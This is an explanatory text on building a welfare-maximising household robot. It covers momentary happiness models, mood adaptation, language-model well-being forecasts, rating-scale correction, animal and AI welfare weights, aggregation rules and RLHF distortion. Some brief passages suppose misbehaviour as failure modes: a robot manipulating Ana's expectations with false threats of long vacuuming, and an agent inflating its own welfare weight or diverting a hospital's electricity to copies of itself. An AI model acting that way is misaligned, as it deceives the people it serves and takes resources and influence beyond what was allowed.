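A comparison model can take account of Ana's morning only if the scenario mentions it. An explicit model of mood carries earlier events forward automatically. The best-known example comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. In their main experiment, 26 people in a brain scanner made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three trials, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The researchers modelled the answers as

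Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σⱼ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σⱼ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σⱼ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

where

- t is the current trial, and each sum runs over the trials j up to and including t;
- CRⱼ is the certain reward, if the person took the sure amount on trial j, and zero otherwise;
- EVⱼ is the expected value of the gamble, meaning its average payout, if the person chose to gamble;
- RPEⱼ is the reward prediction error, which is what the gamble paid minus its expected value;
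- w₀ is the person's baseline, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the strengths of the three influences;
- γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which makes older trials count for less.

The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had about 8% (0.61⁵) of the effect of £1 won just now. Participants finished with an average of £28.51, up from £20, but were no happier than when they started. On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings.

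Surprise had more influence than expectation. The fitted weights for the scanner experiment were about 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors, on a standardised happiness scale. If Ben gambles on winning £2 or nothing and gets nothing, the expected value was £1 and the prediction error is −£1, so his happiness changes by 0.35 − 0.8 = −0.45. If he gets nothing from a gamble between losing £2 and losing nothing, the signs reverse and his happiness changes by +0.45, although he has won £0 in both cases.

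The finding has replicated well. Rutledge and colleagues repeated the experiment as a phone game with 18,420 unpaid players and again found positive weights for all three influences. According to FORRT's online atlas of replications, an independent preregistered repeat, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), mostly confirmed the results.

Later experiments changed the list of influences. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the size of a prize from the chance of winning it. Happiness depended on surprise about whether people won, but not on surprise about how much they won. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that unequal outcomes lowered average happiness whether the person got more or less than their partner. An estimator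 of Ben's mood therefore needs Ana's outcome as an input, even if the aggregation rule adds their scores separately.

For a household robot, the harder problem is quantifying the input to the equation. *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, a review of research on mood, notes that films and music reliably change how people feel but are hard to quantify, while an experimenter can control an amount of money precisely. Vacuum noise is also hard to quantify. A designer could use a comparison model with a restored zero to estimate how bad the noise is, then use the equation to predict how that effect combines with earlier events and fades. The baseline w₀ would have to come from Ana's own ratings. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treats it as a person's set point for happiness, and there is no reason to expect Ana's to match Ben's.

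The equation also gives an agent that maximises its output a troubling incentive to lower people's expectations. Rutledge and colleagues point out that passengers should feel better about a one-hour flight delay if the airline first tells them there is a 50% chance of a six-hour delay. If each hour counts as −1 and the delay will be either one hour or six, the expected value is −3.5, and a one-hour delay produces a prediction error of +2.5. With the weights above, and ignoring the forgetting factor, the passenger's happiness rises by about 0.78, whereas a one-hour delay announced as certain lowers it by 0.52. A robot could exploit this by threatening Ana with three hours of vacuuming and then stopping after thirty minutes. The researchers add that low expectations reduce well-being until the outcome arrives, so a long enough wait would cancel the benefit. The trick would also stop working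 once Ana no longer believed the robot.

### Pleasure and surprise

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, go further and make surprise the whole of happiness. They proposed the definition for artificial agents but also compared it with the phone players' ratings. At each step,

happiness = r + d × V(after) − V(before)

where r is the reward the agent has just received, V is its estimate of all its future reward before and after the step, and d is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In their example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small unexpected reward, but her estimate of the future collapses, so she is unhappy.

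If Ben receives a reward of 1 at every step and d is 0.9, his future is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If he knows this, his happiness at each step is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Daswani and Leike prove that any agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero.

By the same arithmetic, someone who suffers −1 at every step and expects it to continue also has a happiness of −1 + 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 0. That answer is unusable in a hedonic calculation, because constant pain still hurts when it is predictable. Daswani and Leike identify pleasure with the reward r and treat happiness as something else, so an agent that sums pleasure minus pain should sum something like r. Unlike a comparison model, their definition of happiness has a zero, but that zero means only that things are going as expected, which may be wonderful or terrible.

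It is unclear from the phone players' ratings what people mean when they say how happy they are. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.60 for the 2014 equation and 0.59 for a running total of rewards that gives older ones less weight. Daswani and Leike call this inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, which made surprise and reward hard to separate. One of the 2014 laboratory experiments is more informative because it separated the prize from the expectation. Happiness rose with the prize and fell with the expectation. A slider labelled "happy" therefore seems to measure a mixture of pleasure and surprise, and an estimator trained on it will predict that mixture.

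### Adaptation and long forecasts

The hedonic treadmill is people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after a lasting change. Daswani and Leike cite studies of lottery winners, accident victims and people adjusting to paralysis, marriage or divorce, most of which found this return. In their model, it happens because people learn what to expect. If Ben learns that his steady reward of 1 will be 2 from now on, his happiness jumps to 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 9, then drops back to zero at the next step.

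A planner that multiplies someone's first reaction to a change by how long the change lasts will usually overvalue the change. Suppose Ben can afford either a better television or a monthly dinner with friends. The television adds 2 points to his mood for four hours on the first day, or 8 point-hours. Over a year, the total is 2,920 point-hours if the effect never fades, but only about 80 if it shrinks by 10% a day. Twelve dinners that each add 3 points for three hours total 108 point-hours, if he doesn't tire of them. Whether the planner should recommend the television depends almost entirely on how quickly Ben gets used to it.

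That rate matters even more for harms. If the robot assumes that Ana will quickly get used to the noise, it will predict little harm from vacuuming outside her door every day. The same assumption would make a permanent disability seem like a minor harm. The robot can't take the rate from the gambling experiments, because their forgetting factor of 0.61 describes trials that last seconds. People may also adapt much faster to a new television than to pain.

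Even years of mood ratings could mislead the robot. Daswani and Leike suggest that people may attach the words "feeling happy" to a different level of happiness when their circumstances change. Someone with chronic backache, for example, may call a day with her usual pain neutral. If Ana's ratings shift in this way, the noise continues to harm her after they have recovered. A cautious designer would assume that people adapt more slowly to harms than to benefits, and would check whether the robot would make the same choice if adaptation were even slower.

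### Asking a language model

A language model can make a forecast without special training. The robot describes Ana, her night shift and the vacuum in ordinary words and asks the model for a number. (Researchers also use language models as user simulators, which play a person and report a mood that serves as the reward in training.) Some results are encouraging. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) reports close agreement between the models' ratings and people's. But these ratings, again, mostly reflect how a stimulus affects people in general.

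*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test because it compares predictions with individuals' own reports. The researchers took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and turned each person's answers about age, income, health, work, beliefs and so on into a short profile. Four language models then predicted each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

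The models' average error ranged from 1.57 points for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 to 1.80 for Gemma 3. A linear regression had an average error of 1.37, up to 0.43 points lower. A gap of 0.43 points is about as large as the effect of losing a job or getting married. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the survey answers and tested it on the rest, while the language models had seen none of the answers. Still, a designer who can collect real answers would do better to use them.

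The errors were much larger for some groups than for others. (The researchers adjusted the comparisons between named countries for individual differences such as income and health.)

| Group | How the models did |
|---|---|
| People who rated their lives 6 to 8 | Smallest errors |
| People who rated their lives 4 or lower | Largest errors |
| People who rated their lives near 10 | Errors rose again |
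| People at either extreme of income, health or perceived freedom | Larger errors than for people in the middle |
| Mexico, Colombia and Peru | Predicted average or lower satisfaction, though people reported well above average |
| Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe | Predicted only slightly low satisfaction, though people reported the lowest |
| Poorer countries with less internet access | Larger errors than for richer, better-connected countries |

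This pattern is bad for a hedonic agent because a prediction that is several points off for someone at 1 must be too high. The models therefore underestimate misery in the people who most need help. All four are small or medium-sized models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well have smaller errors. But the researchers trace part of the problem to the scarcity of text from poorer countries, which a larger model doesn't automatically correct.

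Life satisfaction also differs from hedonic utility. A planner needs only the differences between actions, so if a model overrates Ana's mood by 1.5 points under both actions, the error cancels. An average error of 1.57 is therefore less serious than it looks. But mistakes about what affects people don't cancel, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues found several. The models underestimated how strongly satisfaction rises with income and with a sense of freedom, and they overestimated the effects of unemployment and poor health. Three of the four also overestimated the benefit of education. These are patterns across people, so they don't directly show how well a model would predict the effect of an action. Still, a model that underrates freedom could easily underrate how much Ben minds when the robot overrules him.

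The researchers attribute such mistakes partly to a reliance on verbal similarity. To test this, they gave the models fake research papers claiming, for example, that people who hear unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then asked about cases in between, such as keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama changed smoothly between the two extremes, although the papers hadn't mentioned the cases in between. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions changed much less. The experiment is weaker evidence of shallow thinking than the researchers suggest, because a sensible person who knew only the fake papers might also guess that a dragon is rather like a dinosaur. The exaggerated effect of education is better evidence, because those predictions can be checked against the survey.

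Giving the model facts helps somewhat. When the researchers told Claude that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan countries, its predictions for four of them moved closer to people's reports, though a gap remained. Its predictions for countries the statement hadn't mentioned also changed. A robot's designer who adds "Ana is sensitive to noise" to the prompt should therefore check whether the predictions for Ben have changed. The published version of the study, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), concludes that model predictions should not replace people's own reports.

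A more recent test comes closer to momentary feeling. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked ten models to report feelings about gains and losses of money. The reports were systematic, but they differed from the human pattern in ways that make them unreliable forecasts of human feelings. The paper suggests two reasons why models might overrate gains. Developers tune them towards responses that people like, which favours agreeable, positive language, and human writing is more positive than human experience. Even a moderate bias could change the robot's decision. In the original example, vacuuming now gives Ben 3 point-hours of relief and lowers Ana's and the dog's combined total by 4.5, so the robot would start vacuuming if its model overstated Ben's relief by more than half.

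More information about the individual might help. In *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026) gave twelve models a few minutes of speech from each of 111 people instead of survey answers. The models had to predict each person's scores on Ryff's scales of psychological well-being, which include purpose in life and personal growth. Somebody with a strong sense of purpose can still have a miserable afternoon, so the robot could not work out when to vacuum from those scores alone, even if the predictions were perfect.

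The most useful test of the robot's forecasts would be at home. Before it vacuums, the robot records a forecast of how Ana will feel, then asks her during or just after the cleaning. If it forecast −2 on ten occasions and she reported an average of −4, it can lower its next forecast by 2. It should do the same on days when it decides to wait, since its choice depends on the forecasts for both vacuuming and waiting. This corrects for the difference between Ana and the typical person, though it means interrupting her sometimes. The dog can't answer, so the robot's forecasts for the dog will still depend on what onlookers think a frightened dog feels.

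## Deciding who counts and adding across individuals

Leaving someone off the list of affected individuals has the same effect as giving them a welfare weight of zero. In the household example, vacuuming now instead of later is worth −2 point-hours to Ana, +3 to Ben and −2.5 to the dog. If the list contains only people, the total is +1 and the robot starts the vacuum. Adding the dog changes the total to −1.5, so the robot waits. Checking the estimates in the decision log wouldn't reveal the omission, because they could all be correct.

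To build the list, the world model must trace each effect of an action to the individuals it reaches. Noise passes through walls, fumes drift through windows, and somebody pays the electricity bill. The robot doesn't need to know who these people are to estimate their losses. Suppose a neighbour has a 0.6 probability of being home now, would lose 0.5 point-hours to the noise if home, and will certainly be out in three hours. Waiting until then would avoid an expected loss of 0.3 point-hours. For four such neighbours, the expected loss is 1.2 point-hours, which is enough to make the robot wait even if it ignores the dog.

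The robot can leave out anyone who fares the same under every option. Leaving out everyone with a small loss is unsafe, because 10,000 people who each lose 0.001 point-hours lose 10 point-hours in total. A cut-off should therefore apply to the group's total loss.

Designers are most likely to leave out those who give them no feedback, such as bystanders, animals and people who don't exist yet. If the robot pours paint thinner down the garden drain, it saves Ben a trip to the tip, but it may harm whoever lives there in ten years. The calculation doesn't discount for time, so an illness then counts as much as the same illness now. An entry such as "future occupants, probably two" is enough to include them.

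### Two people, one scale

Adding Ana's points to Ben's assumes that a point means the same to both. Suppose the robot can set up a film, a card game or a walk, each lasting an hour. Ana and Ben rate how they would feel during each from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral.

| | Ben's rating | Ana's rating | Raw total | Stretched total | Calibrated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 9 | 4 | **3** | −1 | 1 |
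| Cards | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| Walk | 3 | 6 | −1 | **3** | 1 |

For the raw total, the robot subtracts 5 from each rating and adds the results, and the film scores highest. But over the past few months Ben's ratings have run from 0 to 10 and Ana's only from 4 to 6. If the robot stretches her range to match his, it multiplies her points by five, and the walk scores highest. For the calibrated total, the robot shows both of them the same grey circles and asks how dark each one is. Ben's answers run from 2 to 8 and Ana's from 4 to 6, so the robot multiplies her points by three, and the cards score highest.

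Stretching assumes that one person's best and worst moments are as intense as another's. Ana may have had calmer months than Ben. If nothing worse than boredom happened to her, a robot that stretched her ratings would count her boredom as heavily as his worst pain.

The circles come from *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 3,358 online workers in the United States. The workers rated 33 aspects of their own lives on a slider from 0 to 100. They also answered 18 calibration questions, which ought to have the same answer for everybody. For half of these, they rated something visual, such as how dark a circle was or how curvy a line was. For the other half, they read a description of a situation, such as having a certain ability to remember things, and rated it as if it were their own.

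Workers who gave higher numbers to the pictures also tended to give slightly higher numbers to their own lives (a correlation of 0.12). The correlation was 0.39 for the described situations, but that may be partly because they filled in the missing details from their own circumstances.

Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers. In a slightly simplified form, their correction is

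corrected rating = 60 + (r − 60 − α) / β

where

- r is the person's rating;
- α, the shifter, is how many points too high the person rates something that the average person would rate at 60;
- β, the stretcher, is how far the person's ratings move when the average person's move by one point.

The shifter had a standard deviation of almost 8 points, and 95% of stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6. For the same change in feeling, the ratings of a person with a stretcher of 1.6 move four times as far as those of a person with a stretcher of 0.4.

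When the robot compares two of Ana's ratings, her shifter cancels out if it hasn't changed, but her stretcher, β, does not. If her β is 0.5, a 10-point drop in her ratings corresponds to a 20-point drop on the common scale. But β is hard to estimate. With 18 questions, the average standard error was 0.27, so the robot could easily estimate Ana's β as 0.23 or 0.77, which would turn her 10-point drop into 43 points or 13. Because of this error, Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting individuals' ratings and correct group statistics instead.

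A household agent needs the individual correction. It has more time than a survey, so it could ask Ana a few calibration questions a week for years. Her stretcher would probably be stable enough to make this worthwhile. When researchers retested people, typically after seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers persisted, compared with about half for shifters. Until the agent has enough answers, it should keep its estimate of β close to the average of 1.

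We can be less sure that a correction learned from circles applies to feelings. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question, so such a correction would miss the rest. They also tested the correction on workers' ratings of their own height from 0 to 100. The standardised slope between these ratings and the workers' height in feet and inches rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after the correction. This is encouraging, but the correction also removes random error, which made up about four-fifths of the variance it removed from the well-being ratings.

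In comments on the paper, Kaiser (2026) asks whether the results would hold in other cultures and in traditional surveys. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) describes the paper as an interim version that its authors are revising.

### When ratings give only an order

Bond and Lang (2016) raise a more radical objection in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*. They argue that even if everybody uses the scale in the same way, answers such as "pretty happy" only rank levels of happiness, which isn't enough to compare groups' average happiness. In one of their examples, two groups answer as follows.

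| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier. If happiness follows a bell curve in both groups, and the boundaries between the answers are at 0 and 1, B has the higher average (0.60 against 0.50). But B also has the larger standard deviation (0.68 against 0.59), so it has more people at the very bottom.

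The numbers on the curve are arbitrary if happiness has only an order. One can replace each level x with −e^(−cx), where c is any positive number, without changing who is happier than whom. This stretches the bottom of the scale and compresses the top. With c = 2, the averages become about −0.74 for A and −0.76 for B, so A is now happier on average. Bond and Lang prove that some relabelling of this sort reverses the ranking whenever the two spreads differ, as they almost always do in large samples. In the published version (2019), they examine nine prominent areas of happiness research and reject the conditions needed to rank groups without assuming a particular distribution.

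The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the relabelling is believable. With c = 2, the step from −1 to 0 is more than seven times as large as the step from 0 to 1. Asking people to trade a short bad experience against a longer mild one gives some evidence about whether that is true. Bond and Lang accept that tying the scale to an outside measure would solve the problem in principle, though the answer may then depend on the measure chosen.

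Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, show that relabelling the answers can reverse a result only if the effect runs in opposite directions in different parts of the happiness distribution. In the United States between 1973 and 2006, for example, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell as income per head rose. With equal steps between the answers, average happiness fell slightly. It rises if the step up from "not too happy" is more than 2.11 times the step up to "very happy", which Kaiser and Vendrik grant may seem plausible. But no choice of steps makes that rise statistically significant.

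*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) is the largest test so far. Its experiments suggest that most people use rating scales nearly linearly. Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated over 28,000 published estimates from 73 papers on well-being. About 60% could change sign if the ratings showed only order, but only about 25% could if the steps between ratings were unequal by a plausible amount.

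Researchers often want to know only whether something makes people happier or less happy, and those findings are fairly robust. But the robot has to compare the size of Ana's loss with the size of Ben's gain, and Kaiser and Lepinteur find that relative sizes are fragile. Suppose vacuuming takes Ben from −1 to 0 and Ana from 0 to −4. If each step down the scale is 10% larger than the one above it, instead of the same size, Ana's loss grows from 2 to 2.3 point-hours and the combined gain for the two of them shrinks from 1 to 0.7.

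### Animals and AI systems

The dog can't rate grey circles, so its welfare weight has to come from somewhere else. If Ana and Ben each have a weight of one and the dog has a weight of w, the value of vacuuming now instead of later is

−2 + 3 − 2.5w = 1 − 2.5w

The robot vacuums now if w is below 0.4 and waits if w is higher. With the slightly uneven steps described above for Ana, the threshold falls to about 0.27.

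The weight combines two separate uncertainties:

w = p × R

where p is the probability that the animal feels anything at all, and R is its intensity range, the distance between its worst and best possible feelings as a fraction of the human distance. A dog with p = 0.95 and R = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.475, and the robot waits. With R = 0.4, the weight is 0.38 and the robot vacuums. The formula assumes that the hedonic estimator scored the dog's fear on the dog's own scale, where −10 is the worst a dog can feel. If the estimator already reports the fear in human points, multiplying by R discounts it twice.

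Storing p and R separately is best, even though the expected total uses only their product. For example, boiling a thousand crabs with p = 0.1 and R = 1 causes the same expected suffering as boiling a thousand with p = 1 and R = 0.1. But presumably either all crabs feel or none do, so boiling the first group has a 90% chance of causing no suffering and a 10% chance of causing ten times as much as boiling the second. An agent that limits the risk of extreme suffering would treat the two cases differently.

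The best-known weights come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that published estimates for eleven animals in 2023. It searched the scientific literature for about ninety traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel, such as responses to painkillers or the ability to learn from a single bad experience. It used several models to turn these traits into ranges of weights, then adjusted for the probability of sentience. The middle estimates were roughly a half for pigs and a third for chickens. The 90% intervals started below 0.01 for both animals and reached about 1 for pigs and almost 0.9 for chickens. Dogs were not on the list, but if they resemble pigs, the interval covers nearly all the plausible weights, including those that would make the robot vacuum and those that would make it wait.

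Critics object that the result depends heavily on how one counts traits. An animal with half the traits need not feel half as intensely, and many of the traits concern intelligence more than feeling. Counting neurons gives much lower weights. A dog has about half a billion in its cortex and a human about sixteen billion, which would put w near 0.03. Rethink Priorities argues against relying on neuron counts alone, since nobody has shown that a larger brain feels more pain. That is a good reply, but it doesn't make the count of traits more reliable. The estimates are most useful for checking whether a decision stays the same across a wide range of weights, which the decision about the vacuum does not.

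Averaging over the uncertainty creates a further problem, because the decision can depend on whether the robot measures welfare in human points or dog points. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average is 0.5, so in human points vacuuming now is worth 1 − 2.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, and the robot waits. In dog points, the humans' gain of 1 is worth 1/w, which is 10 or 1.1, while the dog's loss is always 2.5. The average value of vacuuming now is then about +3, and the robot vacuums. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem. The designer should choose the unit deliberately. The human unit is the more natural choice, because people know from experience what human pain is like and are uncertain about the dog's.

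For AI systems, there isn't even a rough table of ranges. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic within about a decade, but takes no view on how much such systems would matter. Robust agency means certain advanced forms of planning and reasoning, which the paper suggests might be enough for a system to matter morally. A hedonic calculation can't use the argument from agency unless agency brings feelings with it.

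The same gap limits Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that some existing language agents may have wellbeing whether or not they are conscious. A language agent is a language model with added memory and planning. In one simulated town, an agent whose written goals included holding a Valentine's Day party invited every resident. On several leading theories, that behaviour is enough for the agent to want the party, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent would feel bad if nobody came.

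Long and colleagues suggest that underestimating animals is usually a worse mistake than overestimating them, but that with AI both mistakes could do grave harm. One reason is that a company can run many copies of one system. Ten thousand copies with a weight of 0.001 each count as much as ten people, so a weight that looks negligible could lead an agent to divert a hospital's electricity to the copies. An agent also shouldn't be able to set its own weight, because if it rated its own moods highly, it could raise the total by making happy copies of itself.

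### Sum, average, priority and floor

Once the estimates are in common units, the aggregation rule determines how to weigh one individual's gain against another's loss. Suppose the robot is choosing the evening's music for Ana, Ben and their guest Carla, who dislikes noise. The numbers are each person's total for the evening, in point-hours.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum | Average | Losses tripled | Lowest |
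|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud music | 12 | 12 | −4 | **20** | **6.7** | 12 | −4 |
| Quiet music | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 5 | **15** | 1 |
| Silence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 | **3** |

If the same people exist under every option, the sum and the average always rank the options in the same order. Both are higher with loud music, since Ana and Ben's extra pleasure is larger than Carla's discomfort.

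A priority rule gives extra weight to people who are badly off. The version in the table counts each point-hour below zero three times, and it favours quiet music. The most extreme version uses only the lowest score and favours silence, which gives Carla 2 more point-hours than quiet music but takes 8 from the others. Few people would want that trade for an evening's music, and it gets worse in a larger household, because any number of people could lose a pleasant evening to improve one person's slightly.

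The robot can calculate a sum from the change each action makes for each person, but to give priority to the worst off, it must also know how well each person is already doing, which requires a reliable zero point for everyone. It must also decide whether to apply the extra weight before or after averaging over possible outcomes. Suppose a plan gives Carla an even chance of +6 or −6, and the robot triples losses. Her expected score is 0, so tripling after averaging changes nothing. Tripling the loss before averaging gives (6 − 18) / 2 = −6. Applying the weight before averaging is safer because it gives extra weight to the possibility that she ends up badly off.

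With a floor, the agent rules out any action that leaves someone below a set level, then chooses the remaining action with the highest sum. With a floor of 0 the robot plays quiet music, and with a floor of −5 it plays loud music. Floors are easy to explain, and they partly answer the objection that a sum ignores individual rights. In a population of a million, though, somebody will fall below almost any floor whatever the agent does, so the rule excludes every action unless the designer allows a limited number of people to fall below it.

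### One recipient with an enormous capacity

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets far more pleasure from resources than anyone else does. Suppose an hour of the robot's help gives Ana or Ben 1 point-hour and gives Carla 100. The sum is highest if the robot spends all of its time on Carla until another hour would give her less than 1 point-hour, which may never happen.

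Many people take this as a reason to reject the sum. A utilitarian can reply that the case is hard to imagine fairly, because we picture Carla as an ordinary greedy guest and not as someone whose joy is really a hundred times ours. This reply has some force, but an engineer should worry more about false monsters, people whose feelings only look larger because of how they rate them. If Ben's stretcher is 1.6 and Ana's is 0.4, uncorrected ratings make each change in Ben's feelings look four times as large as the same change in Ana's, and the robot would spend most of its time on Ben because of how he uses a slider.

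Giving everybody the same range prevents this, but it also hides any real difference in capacity. A priority rule helps with pleasure, since Carla soon becomes the best off and her further gains count for less. But it makes the problem worse with pain, because a being that can suffer a hundred times as intensely as a human will usually be the worst off, and the rule then gives extra weight to its already larger numbers. A floor for Ana and Ben protects them more dependably, because it holds whatever Carla's capacity is.

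### When actions change who exists

The sum and the average can favour different options when an action affects how many individuals there will be. Suppose an agent decides whether a kennel breeds 10 dogs with a lifetime score of 8 each or 1,000 with a score of 0.1 each. The average favours the 10 dogs. But the totals are 80 and 100, so the sum favours the 1,000, whose lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit, who made this problem famous in 1984, called it the repugnant conclusion.

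Averaging avoids it but has a worse result. Starting from the 10 happy dogs at +8, the agent could add either 20 fairly happy dogs at +4 or one miserable dog at −5. The first choice lowers the average to 5.3 and the second only to 6.8, so the agent breeds the miserable dog.

A third rule subtracts a fixed amount, say 1, from each life's score before adding. The thousand dogs then score −900, which avoids the repugnant conclusion. But 20 dogs at +0.5 score −10, while a single dog at −8 scores −9, so the agent would again choose to create a suffering dog over mildly happy ones. If the agent instead ignores everyone whose existence depends on its choice, it has no reason to avoid breeding dogs that will live in agony.

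Philosophers, most notably Gustaf Arrhenius, have proved that some failures of this kind are unavoidable, because no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain short lists of conditions that most people find compelling. In 2019 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley applied these theorems to AI. An agent that maximises a utility function ranks every possible outcome, so it must violate at least one of the conditions. Eckersley concluded that powerful systems shouldn't pursue a single fixed objective of this kind, but should leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or remain uncertain about which ranking is right.

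The first part of the argument is hard to dispute, and it applies to any complete ranking, hedonic or not. The recommendation is less convincing. An agent that can't rank two outcomes will still bring about one of them, even if only by doing nothing. If it averages several rankings, weighted by its confidence in each, the result is another complete ranking, which the theorems also cover. Uncertainty is more useful as a reason to hand the decision to people. A robot that vacuums floors almost never changes who exists, so it can use the sum without running into this problem. The kennel's agent can't avoid it, so its designer has to decide which unwelcome conclusion to accept.

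### Why votes can miss the highest average

Asking people which of two actions they prefer and training the agent on their answers may not avoid these problems. Developers tune language models in roughly this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, an algorithm fits one reward to all their choices, and training adjusts the model to increase that reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that this can produce a much lower average utility than people could have had.

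They assume that each person has their own utility, between 0 and 1, for every option. The chance that someone chooses one option over another follows the same curve as in the previous section's comparison models, with the difference between that person's two utilities multiplied by β. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the option that is better for them. This β is unrelated to the stretcher.

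Suppose a cleaning robot serves an apartment building, and β is 5. For the 19% of residents who work nights, a quiet morning is worth 1 and a clean lobby 0. For the other 81%, a clean lobby is worth 0.1 and a quiet morning 0. The night workers choose the quiet morning 99% of the time. The others barely care, so they choose the lobby only 62% of the time. Overall, residents choose the lobby in 50.5% of the comparisons, but its average utility is 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the quiet morning.

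The votes partly reflect how strongly people feel, because those who barely care answer almost at random. If everyone had reliably chosen their favourite, the lobby would have won 81% of the votes. But the chance of choosing one's favourite levels off as preferences get stronger, so a night worker's strong preference can't add much more to the vote than a moderate one.

Gölz and colleagues define the distortion of a training method as the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

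(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the proof already allows for infinitely many. Their proof uses a case much like the apartment building, with the groups balanced so that every vote is a tie. The limit also rises with β: the more reliably people choose what they prefer, the less their choices reveal about how much they care.

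Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It searches for a mix of responses that wins at least half of the comparisons against any other mix. RLHF can do worse. When training can change the model freely, RLHF's distortion at β = 5 is at most about 6.4. But developers usually keep the trained model close to the original, and then its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β.

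The exponential case arises because one reward can't fit the choices of people who disagree. Suppose most comparisons pit one of two responses, a or b, against a popular response c that the original model hardly ever gives. The algorithm fits the reward mainly to how a and b fare against c, so it may rank b above a even if a is far better on average. The trained model has to stay close to the original, so it can't switch to c and gives b instead. If the developer doesn't choose the two responses in each pair independently, there is no limit on how bad the result can be.

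These worst cases don't show how much average utility ordinary training loses. Nash learning wouldn't help the night workers either, since the clean lobby wins the vote. To find out that the quiet morning is better, the robot has to ask the residents how much each option matters to them, for instance how many minutes of noise they would put up with for a clean lobby. It would then have to correct their answers for differences in how they use the scale.

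## Choosing an action with limited time and information

The robot can use its world model, hedonic estimator and aggregation rule to score any plan. To be sure of finding the best plan, it would have to score every possible one, but there are far too many to score even in a small household.

### The planning algorithm

A basic planner works like this:

```
best_value = minus infinity
for each plan in candidate_plans(situation):
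    total = 0
    repeat N times:
        future = sample_future(world_model, situation, plan)
        for each individual i in future:
            U = 0
            for each time step t in future:
                U = U + moment_utility(i, future, t) * step_length
            total = total + weight[i] * U
    value = total / N
    if value > best_value:
        best_value = value
        best_plan = plan
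do the first action of best_plan, observe, and start again
```

The world model samples a future by drawing one course of events at random, according to its own probabilities. Likely futures turn up more often, so the average over N samples approximates V(a). A plan can include conditions, such as "vacuum, but stop if Ana comes out". The robot carries out only the first action before it plans again, because by then it will have more information.

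Suppose a plan is worth 1.5 point-hours in half of its possible futures and −0.5 in the other half. The average of 100 sampled futures will usually fall within 0.2 of the true value, 0.5, and halving that error takes four times as many samples. Rare disasters are harder to estimate this way. If an hour of agony counts as −10,000 point-hours, as before, a one-in-a-thousand chance of that hour should subtract 10 from the plan's value. But 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time, and if it turns up once, it will subtract 100. It is safer to list serious accidents separately and multiply the harm of each by its estimated probability.

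An exhaustive planner would examine every action at every step and every possible outcome. Suppose the robot has five possible actions each half-hour and each action has three possible outcomes. Every extra step then multiplies the number of branches by 15, and the estimator has to score Ana, Ben and the dog after each outcome.

| Steps ahead | Time covered | Calls to the estimator | Time at a million calls a second |
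|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 45 | Under a millisecond |
| 2 | 1 hour | 720 | Under a millisecond |
| 3 | 1.5 hours | 10,845 | 0.01 seconds |
| 6 | 3 hours | 37 million | 37 seconds |
| 12 | 6 hours | 417 trillion | 13 years |

Extra individuals are cheap by comparison, since a fourth would add only a third to each figure. The steps cause the explosion.

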